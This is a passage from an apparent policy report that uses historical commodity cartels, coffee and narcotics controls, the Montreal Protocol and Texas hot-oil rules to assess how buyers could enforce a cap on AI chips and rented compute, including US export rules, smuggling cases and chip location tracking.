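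Christopher Gilbert, an economist who studied these agreements for the World Bank, puts more emphasis on changes in policy. In *International Commodity Control* (Gilbert, 1995), he argues that quotas and central marketing boards belonged to an older way of running an economy. Governments in producing countries had since come to favour efficient production, quality and open markets, and no longer had the institutions or the conviction to hold output back. On this view, supply limits can end because members stop believing in them, even without a strong new competitor.

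The two explanations have different consequences for AI. Before signing an agreement, governments could check how much of the supply it would control by counting the factories outside it. A change of belief is much harder to predict. Governments would agree to an AI cap because they feared dangerous systems, and support could disappear if several years passed without an accident, regardless of what had happened to supply.

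### Where the comparison with AI chips holds

A cap on AI chips would start with better control over supply than any of these schemes had, except perhaps the one on the newest memory chips. Anyone with suitable land could plant rubber, and many countries have tin or oil, whereas leading AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML. The 1986 agreement did not restrict sales of chipmaking machines to Korea, so Japanese companies' 99% share of production of 1-megabit chips protected them only briefly. US toolmakers had opposed the complaint that led to the agreement because they depended on orders from Japan. ASML would have a similar reason to oppose limits on its sales.

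New chip factories also take longer to reach mass production now. A leading one takes three to five years, while a memory plant in the 1980s took one and a half to two and a half years.

The four schemes tried to raise or stabilise prices, so weak demand undermined them. It left the tin manager with unwanted metal and forced Saudi Arabia to cut output repeatedly. A safety cap limits a quantity, so a fall in demand for AI chips would make it easier to keep. In this respect, a chip cap would be less fragile than the tin and oil cases suggest. It would also need no buffer stock, since nobody would have to buy surplus chips from producers outside the cap. It would probably erode gradually rather than collapse in a day.

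Permitted producers might also come to support the cap. Japanese chipmakers resisted MITI's limits at first, but they earned very large profits in 1988 and by 1989 were restricting output for their own benefit. Such a price cartel harms buyers, but it would help governments that wanted fewer chips made. TSMC and its competitors might find that they could raise their profits by making fewer chips, though they would have less reason to do so if governments taxed away the extra profit.

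Other differences make a chip cap harder to sustain. A scheme to control prices can succeed despite a good deal of leakage, and OPEC has survived decades of cheating by its members. If producers exceed an oil quota by 10%, the price is somewhat lower than it would have been. The same excess over a chip quota could be enough for a forbidden training run, so a safety cap might not last a year with similar cheating.

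The price schemes could also be relaxed under pressure. When rubber became too expensive in 1926, Britain allowed full exports for most of the year and restricted them again later. Governments that relaxed an AI cap would be permitting more of what they consider dangerous, and tightening it again would not undo what developers had learned in the meantime.

Improvements in method would probably be a greater problem for an AI cap too. Better tyres once turned an expected rubber boom into a slump, but they only reduced the need for rubber, whereas better training methods would defeat the purpose of a chip cap. None of the four cases is a precedent for this, so how long their limits lasted does not account for one of the main ways an AI cap could fail.

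Finally, the four cases are well known partly because they ended badly or caused a political row, and historians have written less about limits that worked quietly. Other cases would give a different impression. The diamond cartel led by De Beers operated for about a hundred years before it first broke down, and a South African cement cartel lasted forty. Levenstein and Suslow also found 50 separate periods of cooperation in 19 industries that scholars had studied in detail. These periods lasted 14 years on average, well above the averages in the larger samples, although the median was only six. Researchers may have chosen to study industries with unusually long or eventful histories.

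Even the tin agreements alone can support opposite conclusions about how long supply limits last. They lasted 29 years counting from the first pact in 1956, but only about three from the start of the sixth. For most of those 29 years, no producer outside the agreements was as important as Brazil later became.

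## When did buyers and importers make a supply limit hold?

Buying countries have several times kept a supply limit in place by refusing goods made outside it. Coffee importers helped enforce export quotas for about 16 years between 1963 and 1989. Limits on legal narcotics have been in force since 1933, and limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer since 1989. In the United States, a federal ban on shipping illegally produced oil supported state quotas from 1935 to 1972. Some goods evaded each of the four limits, mainly in places where no buyer was checking.

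### Why producers struggle to police themselves

A producer who agrees to a quota can often earn more by breaking it. Suppose ten exporters each supply a tenth of the world's coffee. *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 1995) cites an estimate of about 0.2 for the short-run elasticity of demand for coffee, which means a small increase in supply lowers the price a lot. If one exporter sells 10% more, world supply rises by 1% and the price falls by about 5%. That exporter's income rises by almost 5%, while the other nine each lose about 5%. If all ten sell 10% more, the price falls by 38% and each exporter's income falls by about a third.

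Small producers have the most to gain from cheating. If the extra goods cost nothing to supply, a producer can raise its income by selling slightly more whenever its market share is smaller than the elasticity of demand. An exporter with 1% of the coffee market would keep nearly all the gain from extra sales. Brazil, with more than a third of the market in the 1970s, would have lost money by exceeding its quota.

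Producers that have not agreed to a quota can also undermine it. Brazil tried to support the coffee price on its own, and destroyed 78 million 60-kilogram bags between 1931 and 1944, about three and a half years of its production. Other Latin American exporters refused to restrict their sales. In 1937 Brazil decided to win back its market share, and its exports rose by about 40% in two years.

Latin American exporters tried again in 1957, this time with quotas for several countries, and most African producers joined in 1959. But they had no formal system for checking exports, and fraud was common. Importing countries can check shipments more easily because their customs officers already inspect cargo at ports, which is far more practical than watching millions of coffee farms. The officers can also turn away coffee from members that cheat and from countries outside the agreement.

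### How importers enforced the coffee quotas

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 included 22 importing countries. The most important, the United States, had bought more than half of the world's coffee imports in 1960. Members set a total export quota each year and divided it among the exporting countries, mostly according to their past sales. Each shipment carried a certificate of origin so that officials could count the coffee against the right country's quota. Importing members also agreed to limit their purchases from non-members to their 1960–1962 average.

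Proper enforcement took about three years to begin. Importing members did not have to refuse uncertified coffee from other members until October 1964. Some exporters then used invalid certificates and, according to Foli, argued that the agreement did not require certificates to be valid. The International Coffee Organization, which ran the scheme, later introduced official stamps. Each exporting country received only enough stamps for its quota, and customs officers had orders to reject coffee without them.

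US customs officers also needed a new law before they could enforce the agreement. The Senate Finance Committee's *Coffee* (1965) recommended a bill to let the president demand certificates and restrict imports from non-members. Congress passed the bill in May 1965, almost three years after countries began signing the agreement.

The agreement had a large loophole. To develop new markets, it let exporters sell unlimited amounts to 33 countries that drank little coffee, including Japan and the Soviet bloc. Coffee was cheaper there, so traders could resell it in the United States or Western Europe at a profit. Morocco and Aruba, which grew no coffee, appeared in the trade figures as large exporters. People in the business called the resold coffee "tourist coffee". From 1968, exporters had to mark bags bound for these countries "New Markets", and if the coffee reached a regulated market, officials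 deducted it from the exporter's quota.

*Market Power in International Commodity Trade* (Igami 2015) estimates that, despite these leaks, the quotas raised the price to 75% above what it would have been if each exporting country had chosen its own sales. This moved about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. Coggins compares five agreements that included both exporters and importers, covering coffee, cocoa, sugar, natural rubber and tin, and considers the coffee agreement the only one that achieved anything like its original aims. Having importers as members was therefore not enough to make an agreement succeed.

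The agreements lasted 27 years, but quotas were in force for only about 16 of them. In 1972 the exporters could not agree on new quotas after a fall in the dollar reduced their real earnings. Frost destroyed about half of Brazil's coffee trees in 1975, and prices stayed too high for quotas until 1980. Members suspended quotas again from February 1986 to October 1987, after another price rise.

The customs checks limited exports but not production. Coffee stocks in producing countries grew from 6.5 million bags in the mid-1950s to 83 million in 1966, about 1.7 times the total export quota for 1963–64. Brazil paid growers to destroy 1.7 billion of its 4.1 billion coffee trees between 1962 and 1967, but exporting countries still had enough coffee in storage to flood the market if importers stopped checking.

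### Why the United States enforced the quotas, and why it stopped

The United States helped keep the coffee it imported expensive mainly for foreign policy reasons. After the Cuban revolution, the Kennedy administration feared that economic failure elsewhere in Latin America would spread communism. Six Latin American countries got more than half of their export earnings from coffee. The United States had already agreed to coffee import quotas in 1940, partly to keep Latin American governments from siding with Germany and its allies.

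US coffee companies supported the 1962 agreement because they feared that turmoil in producing countries would interrupt their supplies. The Senate Finance Committee added that consumers would benefit from steadier prices. The United States held 400 of the importers' 1,000 votes, enough to block any annual quota it considered too low. Without an agreed quota, exports would be unlimited.

Five senators on the committee disagreed. They calculated that every extra cent per pound cost Americans $32.5 million a year, so the 15-cent rise since December 1963 was costing them $487 million. They compared this to a 20% tax for the benefit of foreign growers. They counted the whole increase as a cost of the agreement, although the State Department said frost and drought in 1963 had cut Brazil's output to a quarter of its normal level. But Congress shared enough of their concern to reserve the power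 to end enforcement early if it found that coffee prices had risen without good reason.

By the late 1980s, the reasons for paying these higher prices had weakened, and US importers began to favour free trade. The threat of communism in Latin America probably seemed less urgent. Exporters were selling surplus coffee to non-members at large discounts, so Americans were paying more than other buyers for the same product. The agreement penalised exporters for exceeding their quotas, for example by deducting 110% of the excess from later quotas, but Foli notes that the International Coffee Organization failed to impose these penalties. Americans also wanted more high-quality beans, which the fixed national quotas made harder to obtain.

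Proposals to stop the discounted sales divided the exporting countries. Bohman and Jarvis (1990), in *The International Coffee Agreement*, calculated that many exporters should oppose quotas on sales to non-members unless they received a large share of those quotas. Negotiations broke down in July 1989, and the export quotas lapsed.

Brazil, Colombia and Mexico then released large amounts of coffee. The New York price of Brazilian coffee fell from $1.15 a pound in June to $0.78 in July, and averaged about 70 cents over the next four years. Igami attributes four-fifths of the later price decline to the end of the agreement. The United States left the International Coffee Organization in 1993, saying it lacked the support at home to stay.

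That September, 28 producing countries with nearly 90% of world supply agreed to withhold coffee without the importers' help, which one analyst called an "honesty plan". The plan seemed to work at first, as the price rose from less than 70 cents to more than a dollar by May 1994. But the group closed in early 2002 after prices collapsed. By then Vietnam, which was not a founding member, was the world's second-largest coffee producer.

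### Narcotics

In the 1920s, drug traffickers got much of their supply from legal factories in Europe, which made far more morphine and heroin than doctors needed. In 1925, governments signed an opium convention that introduced the first international checks. The exporting country authorised a narcotics shipment only after seeing an import certificate issued by the importing country. The certificates stopped open sales to unapproved buyers but did not limit how much factories made.

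A second convention added that limit in 1931. It aimed to restrict manufacture to the world's legitimate medical and scientific needs, according to the treaty text in the State Department's *Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs* (1931). Each government had to estimate its country's need for each drug in the coming year, and an international body examined the estimates. A country's factories could then make enough for its own needs and for authorised exports. According to UNODC's *The international system of narcotics control*, this was the first international agreement to regulate a group of manufactured products. It covered every stage from the arrival of raw materials at the factory to the patient's use of the drug.

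The convention also limited exports to countries that had not signed it. If a government submitted no estimate, the international body made one for it, and exporters had to respect that figure. Members had to stop authorising exports to any country that had imported more than its estimate. A country outside the convention could therefore buy medicine but could not easily become a depot for surplus drugs in the way that Aruba later became one for coffee.

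The convention took effect in July 1933. Governments carried its system of estimates and import certificates over into the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs in 1961, and they still use it. Legal factories largely stopped supplying traffickers during the 1930s, partly because of the convention and partly because several European countries had already tightened their own laws before it took effect.

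Traffickers responded by making the drugs themselves, at first in secret workshops in China and elsewhere. Opium poppies grow in many countries, and a small laboratory can turn opium into heroin, so an illegal producer needs nothing from a licensed factory. Afghan farmers alone harvested an estimated 8,200 tonnes of opium in 2007, after 74 years of limits on legal manufacture. The convention controlled licensed producers but could not make the drugs scarce, because illegal producers took their place.

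The limit on legal drugs is also only as strict as the estimates used to set it. Between 2002 and 2013, as opioid overdose deaths rose, US officials more than quadrupled the national production quota for oxycodone, a strong painkiller. Factories could therefore supply far too much while staying within the quota.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and insulating foam. Each member must limit both its production and its consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country with no chemical factories therefore has to limit its imports, so both exporters and importers have a duty to check the trade.

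The treaty also penalized countries that stayed outside it by restricting their trade with members. The original text of *Article 4*, on the UN Environment Programme's website, required every member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Members then had to list products that contained the chemicals, and those that didn't object to the list had to ban imports of these products from non-members too. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could no longer export the chemicals to non-members.

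Under the amended text published by UNEP, non-members could avoid these trade restrictions by submitting their data and fully complying with the limits. They therefore had little to gain from refusing to join, since they had to accept similar limits to keep trading normally.

Brack found that the negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of the trade ban. Some had mainly wanted to persuade countries to join, while others had wanted to stop chemical companies from moving to countries without limits. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* adds that such bans stop countries outside an agreement from benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing.

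Every country eventually joined the protocol, and members have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it bans, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The trade ban probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because developing countries also received money and later deadlines, and companies found substitutes for most uses. Those substitutes made giving up CFCs much cheaper than giving up a product that has none.

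### The unreported CFC-11

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Production was supposed to have ended by 2010. Emissions should then have fallen steadily as the gas leaked out of old foam and cooling equipment, but they began to rise in 2013.

Two networks of monitoring stations measure CFC-11 in the air at remote sites. Its concentration fell by 0.8% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2018. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the world emitted 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, about 13,000 tonnes more than the average for 2002 to 2012. Concentrations in the northern hemisphere increasingly exceeded those in the southern hemisphere, which pointed to a source in the north.

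Measurements from other stations, downwind of eastern China, traced much of the source to that region. Its annual emissions were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, which is about 60% of the global increase, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 20% to 100%. Nobody has located the rest, partly because few regions have monitoring stations close enough to their factories.

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that extra emissions totaled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes by 2019. Production was probably much higher, since most of the gas stays in foam for years. Estimates of production for 2013 to 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Developing countries together reported producing less than 50,000 tonnes a year at their peak in the late 1990s, so secret production may have exceeded the legal production it replaced.

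The unexpected emissions became public in 2018. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found widespread use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry, with more than 85% of the companies it surveyed confirming that they used it. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts compared with the emissions, but the government tightened its monitoring and enforcement. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for around 60% of the decline.

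Correcting the problem therefore took about six years, including five before the world knew about it. The violation should delay the ozone layer's global recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years, but it would have done much more damage if it had continued.

The import ban did little to prevent this violation. The chemical could go from factory to foam maker without leaving China, so foreign customs officers had nothing to inspect. The foam makers were willing buyers, and only their own government could check them. The protocol also relied on countries to report their own production. In the 1990s, its compliance committee asked 16 countries to explain why they had repeatedly failed to report, and four did not cooperate.

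A legal exemption may cause more harm than the secret factories did. The protocol does not restrict ozone-damaging chemicals that companies use to make other chemicals, because negotiators expected only about 0.5% to escape and production to decline. Like the coffee exporters' freedom to supply new markets, the exemption seemed minor when countries agreed to it. But an April 2026 study, reported by Down To Earth, found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, these emissions could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

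### Hot oil

In October 1930, drillers discovered a huge oil field in East Texas. Thousands of landowners and companies pumped oil as fast as they could, and by mid-1931 the price had fallen from about a dollar a barrel to as little as 10 cents. The Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, set production limits, but many producers ignored them. In August 1931 the governor sent the National Guard to shut down the field. Producers exceeded the limits again after the field reopened.

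People called this illegal production "hot oil". Texas could punish producers within its borders, but it had little power over buyers in other states. In 1933 Congress allowed the president to ban interstate shipments of hot oil. The Supreme Court struck down that power in January 1935, in Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan, because Congress had given the president too little guidance on how to use it.

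Congress passed the Connally Hot Oil Act about six weeks later. The act made it a crime to ship oil produced above a state's limit across state lines. It also covered products made from such oil, so a refinery could not make hot oil legal by turning it into petrol. Federal officials could require a certificate of clearance before a shipment left the field. Violators faced a fine of up to $2,000 and six months in prison, and courts could order the oil seized.

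Unlike in the other cases, many buyers here wanted the illegal oil. Refineries were happy to have cheap oil, so the federal government had to stop the trade on behalf of the producing states. It could do this because most of the oil had to leave Texas through a limited number of pipelines, railways and ports. Many large oil companies also supported the limits because the low price was hurting them.

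The act was due to expire in 1937, but Congress extended it and made it permanent in 1942. Texas continued to hold back oil production until 1972, when demand had caught up with what its wells could supply. By then, the ban on hot oil had supported the state's limits for 37 years. The Texas regulator also helped by policing wells much better than it had in 1931.

The act enforced only the limits that states had chosen to set. Illinois set none, and its output grew from less than 5 million barrels in 1936 to almost 150 million in 1940. Its producers could legally ship all of this oil to other states. Foreign oil was a greater problem after the Second World War, and Texas had to cut output as imports grew. The federal government imposed import quotas in 1959 to protect domestic producers, but in the early 1960s many Texas wells could operate for only about eight days a month.

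### What made buyer enforcement work

The same four conditions helped in all these cases, although none of the regimes met them all fully.

| Regime | Few entry points | Goods traceable to their maker | The enforcer's own reason | Penalty for staying outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Ports of importing members | Certificates and stamps by country | Fear of communism in Latin America | Limited sales to members |
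| Legal narcotics | Licensed factories and importers | Papers for each shipment | Addiction at home | Imports limited to estimated need |
| CFCs | Chemical factories and ports | Customs records, but none for secret production | Damage to health from ozone loss | No trade in the chemicals with members |
| Hot oil | Pipelines, railways and ports | Certificates of clearance | Stability of the US oil industry | None for states without limits |

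How long a limit lasts probably depends most on the enforcer's reason for enforcing it. Countries that imported narcotics and CFCs were protecting their own people from harm, and their governments have kept enforcing the limits through many changes of leadership. The coffee quotas raised prices for American coffee drinkers, who got little in return except steadier supplies and a foreign policy benefit. The quotas ended soon after US importers decided they no longer benefited.

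A large buyer can penalize suppliers who sell outside a limit, as long as those suppliers have few other customers. As the US share of coffee imports fell, its votes in the coffee council fell from 400 to 268 of the importers' 1,000 by 1986. Other markets had become more important, so exporters had more places to sell coffee outside their quotas. The Montreal Protocol became harder to avoid as it gained members, because each new member left the countries still outside with one fewer customer.

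Being able to trace goods helps inspectors only if a missing or false certificate has consequences. In the first years of the coffee agreement, exporters could use invalid papers because importers accepted them. Hot oil was physically the same as legal oil, but a shipper without a certificate could lose the whole cargo.

Imports are easier to check when they enter through only a few points, but port officials cannot see goods that are made and used in the same country. Foreign buyers could still have pressed China over its CFC-11 by refusing products made with the foam, but they would first have had to know about the secret factories. Air samples eventually revealed the factories because CFC-11 escapes into the atmosphere and lasts there for decades, whereas most goods leave no such trace.

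## Who would have to refuse chips and computing made outside an AI cap?

A handful of American companies own most AI chips, so a boycott of chips made outside a cap could cover most of the market with few participants. But buyers would also have to refuse computing rented from data centres that use outside chips, and AI services that depend on those chips, neither of which passes through a port.

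No group of importers has tried refusing chips made outside a cap. A cap would need buyers to turn away certain suppliers, but existing rules mostly restrict sales, as when the United States tries to keep its chips from certain buyers. The largest case of an importer refusing AI chips is China, which kept out several hundred thousand Nvidia chips in 2026 for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Who owns and buys the chips

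Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute. All five have their headquarters in the United States, so one government could order them to refuse chips made outside the cap. Outside China, most of the remaining compute belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, other businesses and governments.

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to October 2026. Licensed sales of its older Hopper chips to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2% of total revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Governments are becoming more important customers, and PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that Nvidia's revenue from "sovereign AI", meaning national AI projects, more than tripled. A government that buys chips to avoid depending on foreigners would probably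 be harder to bring into a boycott than a company that answers to a regulator.

If the five large companies refused outside chips, a new manufacturer would lose most of its potential market. That might make its factory unprofitable, but it would not prevent a forbidden training run. The 29% of compute held outside those companies is nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for 58 clusters of 100,000. Smaller buyers would therefore have to join the boycott too, and there are many more of them to inspect.

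### Rented computing and AI services

Customs officers can inspect a crate of servers and its papers, but they have no shipment to check when a company rents chips abroad, because the company only sends data over a network and receives the results. For years, US export law had a gap for such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing power was not covered, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer.

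AI services are even harder to check. Customers can't tell from the answers they buy which chips produced them, and the company selling the service may be renting its computing from someone else. A developer could also train a model on outside chips and then run it on permitted ones, so importers would have to check where a model was trained as well as where it runs. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If so, people around the world who used its chatbot were using a product of those chips, which port inspections could not have prevented.

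The US rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes part of this gap. It covers chips that data centres already own. If an operator starts using them to give a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of computing power, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for restricted companies, which brings some AI services under control.

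The permitted amount, about 750 H100s, is still large compared with some proposed caps. Running at full speed, 750 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in about 15 days. Enforcing that ceiling would require a much lower threshold, which would mean checking many more customers.

The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS had urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, and Congress has not done so. WilmerHale is therefore not sure BIS has authority for everything in the rule. Nvidia has asked Congress to settle the question with legislation.

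Renting seems to have given China more access to Nvidia's chips than buying did. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China at the latest quarter's rate would be worth only about $10 billion a year. Yet Nvidia expects no loss of total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. During a shortage, a supplier outside the cap would also have other customers waiting, so a boycott would hurt it only if so many buyers took part that the rest could not buy all its output.

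### Country limits that nobody enforced

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a plan to ration AI chips by country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, sorted countries into three groups. Exporters could expect approval for sales to close allies and refusal for sales to China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country had an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, and exporters could expect refusal once it was used up.

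Total processing performance is the US government's measure of a chip's speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the allocation equaled roughly 50,000 H100s, or about 0.25% of the 20 million AI chips that designers had shipped by late 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes how a government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States certain assurances.

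A new president took office five days after the Diffusion rule appeared. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Exporters now need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil instead, with no fixed limits on amounts. The Diffusion rule therefore left no evidence about whether country limits can work, though it did show how quickly a government can abandon a cap that its predecessor designed.

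### The 75,000-chip limit and China's refusal

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The licensing rule that followed in January limited China's total to half the number sold to US customers. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate that this would allow about 900,000 chips. In March, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that US officials had discussed a further limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese company. That was less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted, according to The Edge Singapore.

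By May the Commerce Department had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. The Financial Times later put the allowance at 100,000. The difference mattered little because the Chinese government was blocking the purchases.

Beijing effectively stopped sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip around August 2025. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and other officials warned technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026).

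China's government relaxed its position slightly in July. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that it wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of computing for training while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials approved purchases case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s in the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, without giving a reason. Its $2.4 billion of such sales in the previous quarter would be about 90,000 chips at $27,000 each. The US limit of 75,000 chips per company would have allowed ten companies to buy 750,000, so it probably never restricted anyone.

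China's refusal had a much larger effect. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Their total computing power is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A government with firm control over its ports and largest companies can evidently refuse AI chips in large numbers, even when those companies badly want them.

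CNA's sources said that small quantities of chips still arrived through intermediaries, and that an H200 server with eight chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card. If an importing country refused only the best chips, its companies might likewise buy large numbers of weaker ones.

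China's experience is only partly relevant to a cap. Beijing refused the chips in order to help its own chipmakers, so it expected to gain something from the shortage. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad, which made the refusal easier to bear. Chinese officials could also call companies in and tell them not to buy, whereas many governments would need a new law, as the United States did before its customs officers could enforce the coffee certificates.

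### How many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled AI chips relies on indirect evidence and has a wide range. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be worth about $20 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

Court cases make smuggling on this scale plausible but do not confirm the estimated total. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. One of the three was a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). Together these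 would total at least $800 million, so the publicly known cases probably cover only a minority of the estimated total.

Rounds' bill, which has passed the Senate but not the House, would pay people who report smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Similar rewards could help enforce a cap, since a data centre's employees know which chips it uses and customs officers often don't.

### Checking where chips are

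The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips with some means of showing whether they have gone to a forbidden country. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. The act had not become law by 5 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

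The requirement is looser than its supporters' descriptions suggest. In the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose it and could choose among several methods, including on-site audits and signals that reveal a chip's location. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" inspections when they need to be random or at very short notice. Rehman, who has no legal training, also thinks the deadlines are far too long. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version does not require tracking technology and lets the department waive some rules if they would harm US competitiveness.

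Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

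On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where chips are. The software now monitors just over 100,000 chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), about half a percent of all the AI chips shipped by late 2025.

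Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not always, since Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor are less than 20 miles apart. It is not enough to identify the data centre. A cap would therefore need inspections as well, especially if it limited the number of chips in one cluster.

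### What importers would need

Importers would first need a way to tell permitted chips from those made outside the cap. A shared register could provide this, as certificates of origin did for coffee. The plant that packages a chip would enter its serial number, performance and first owner, and later owners would record each sale, move and retirement. Customs officers would refuse any unregistered chip, and inspectors would compare the register with the chips they found in data centres.

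Parts of such a register already exist. Exporters who send chips to US-owned companies in the five newly licensed countries must give BIS a monthly report listing the buyer, its parent company, the destination, the product, its performance and the quantity. These reports cover shipments but do not track individual chips. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The two figures are more useful together, because a site that draws far more power than its declared chips need probably has undeclared ones.

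Chips already in service are a problem for any register, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million of them to remain untraced. As long as honest owners had unregistered chips, an inspector who found one could not tell whether it was an old chip or a new one from an outside factory. Governments would need to let owners register old chips without penalty until a set date, after which every unregistered chip would be illegal.

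The register alone would not cover computing and services from abroad. Cloud companies and AI providers would have to certify which chips they used, and their customers would have to refuse any provider that did not.

| What buyers refuse | Where someone could check | Nearest existing measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from the register | Ports and data centres | US monthly export reports and Malaysia's planned disclosures |
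| Computing rented from outside data centres | Contracts and payments between cloud companies and customers | US remote-access rule |
| AI services that use outside chips, or models trained on them | Audits of the provider's computing records | The same rule's coverage of companies that train models for restricted firms |

The third row is the weakest. A country could block a large foreign provider that refused an audit, as it can block other websites, and forbid its companies to pay that provider. Blocking a model that anyone could download would be much harder, because copies might already be running on permitted chips inside the country.

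To deter buyers, penalties would have to cost them more than they saved by using chips made outside the cap. The US government has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by imposing import restrictions and adding companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. A cap's members could go further and stop selling chips to any data centre or country that bought from outside suppliers.

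That penalty is also the main reason to join, because members would have secure access to permitted chips. Companies already accept monitoring to get access. Nvidia requires cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join its monitoring programme if they want official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But a strict production quota would leave members with fewer chips to offer in exchange for cooperation, and the resulting scarcity would make outside chips more attractive. Importers who feared advanced AI themselves would need less persuading, and the history of narcotics and ozone controls suggests they would also stay longer.

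### Cost, sovereignty and unequal access

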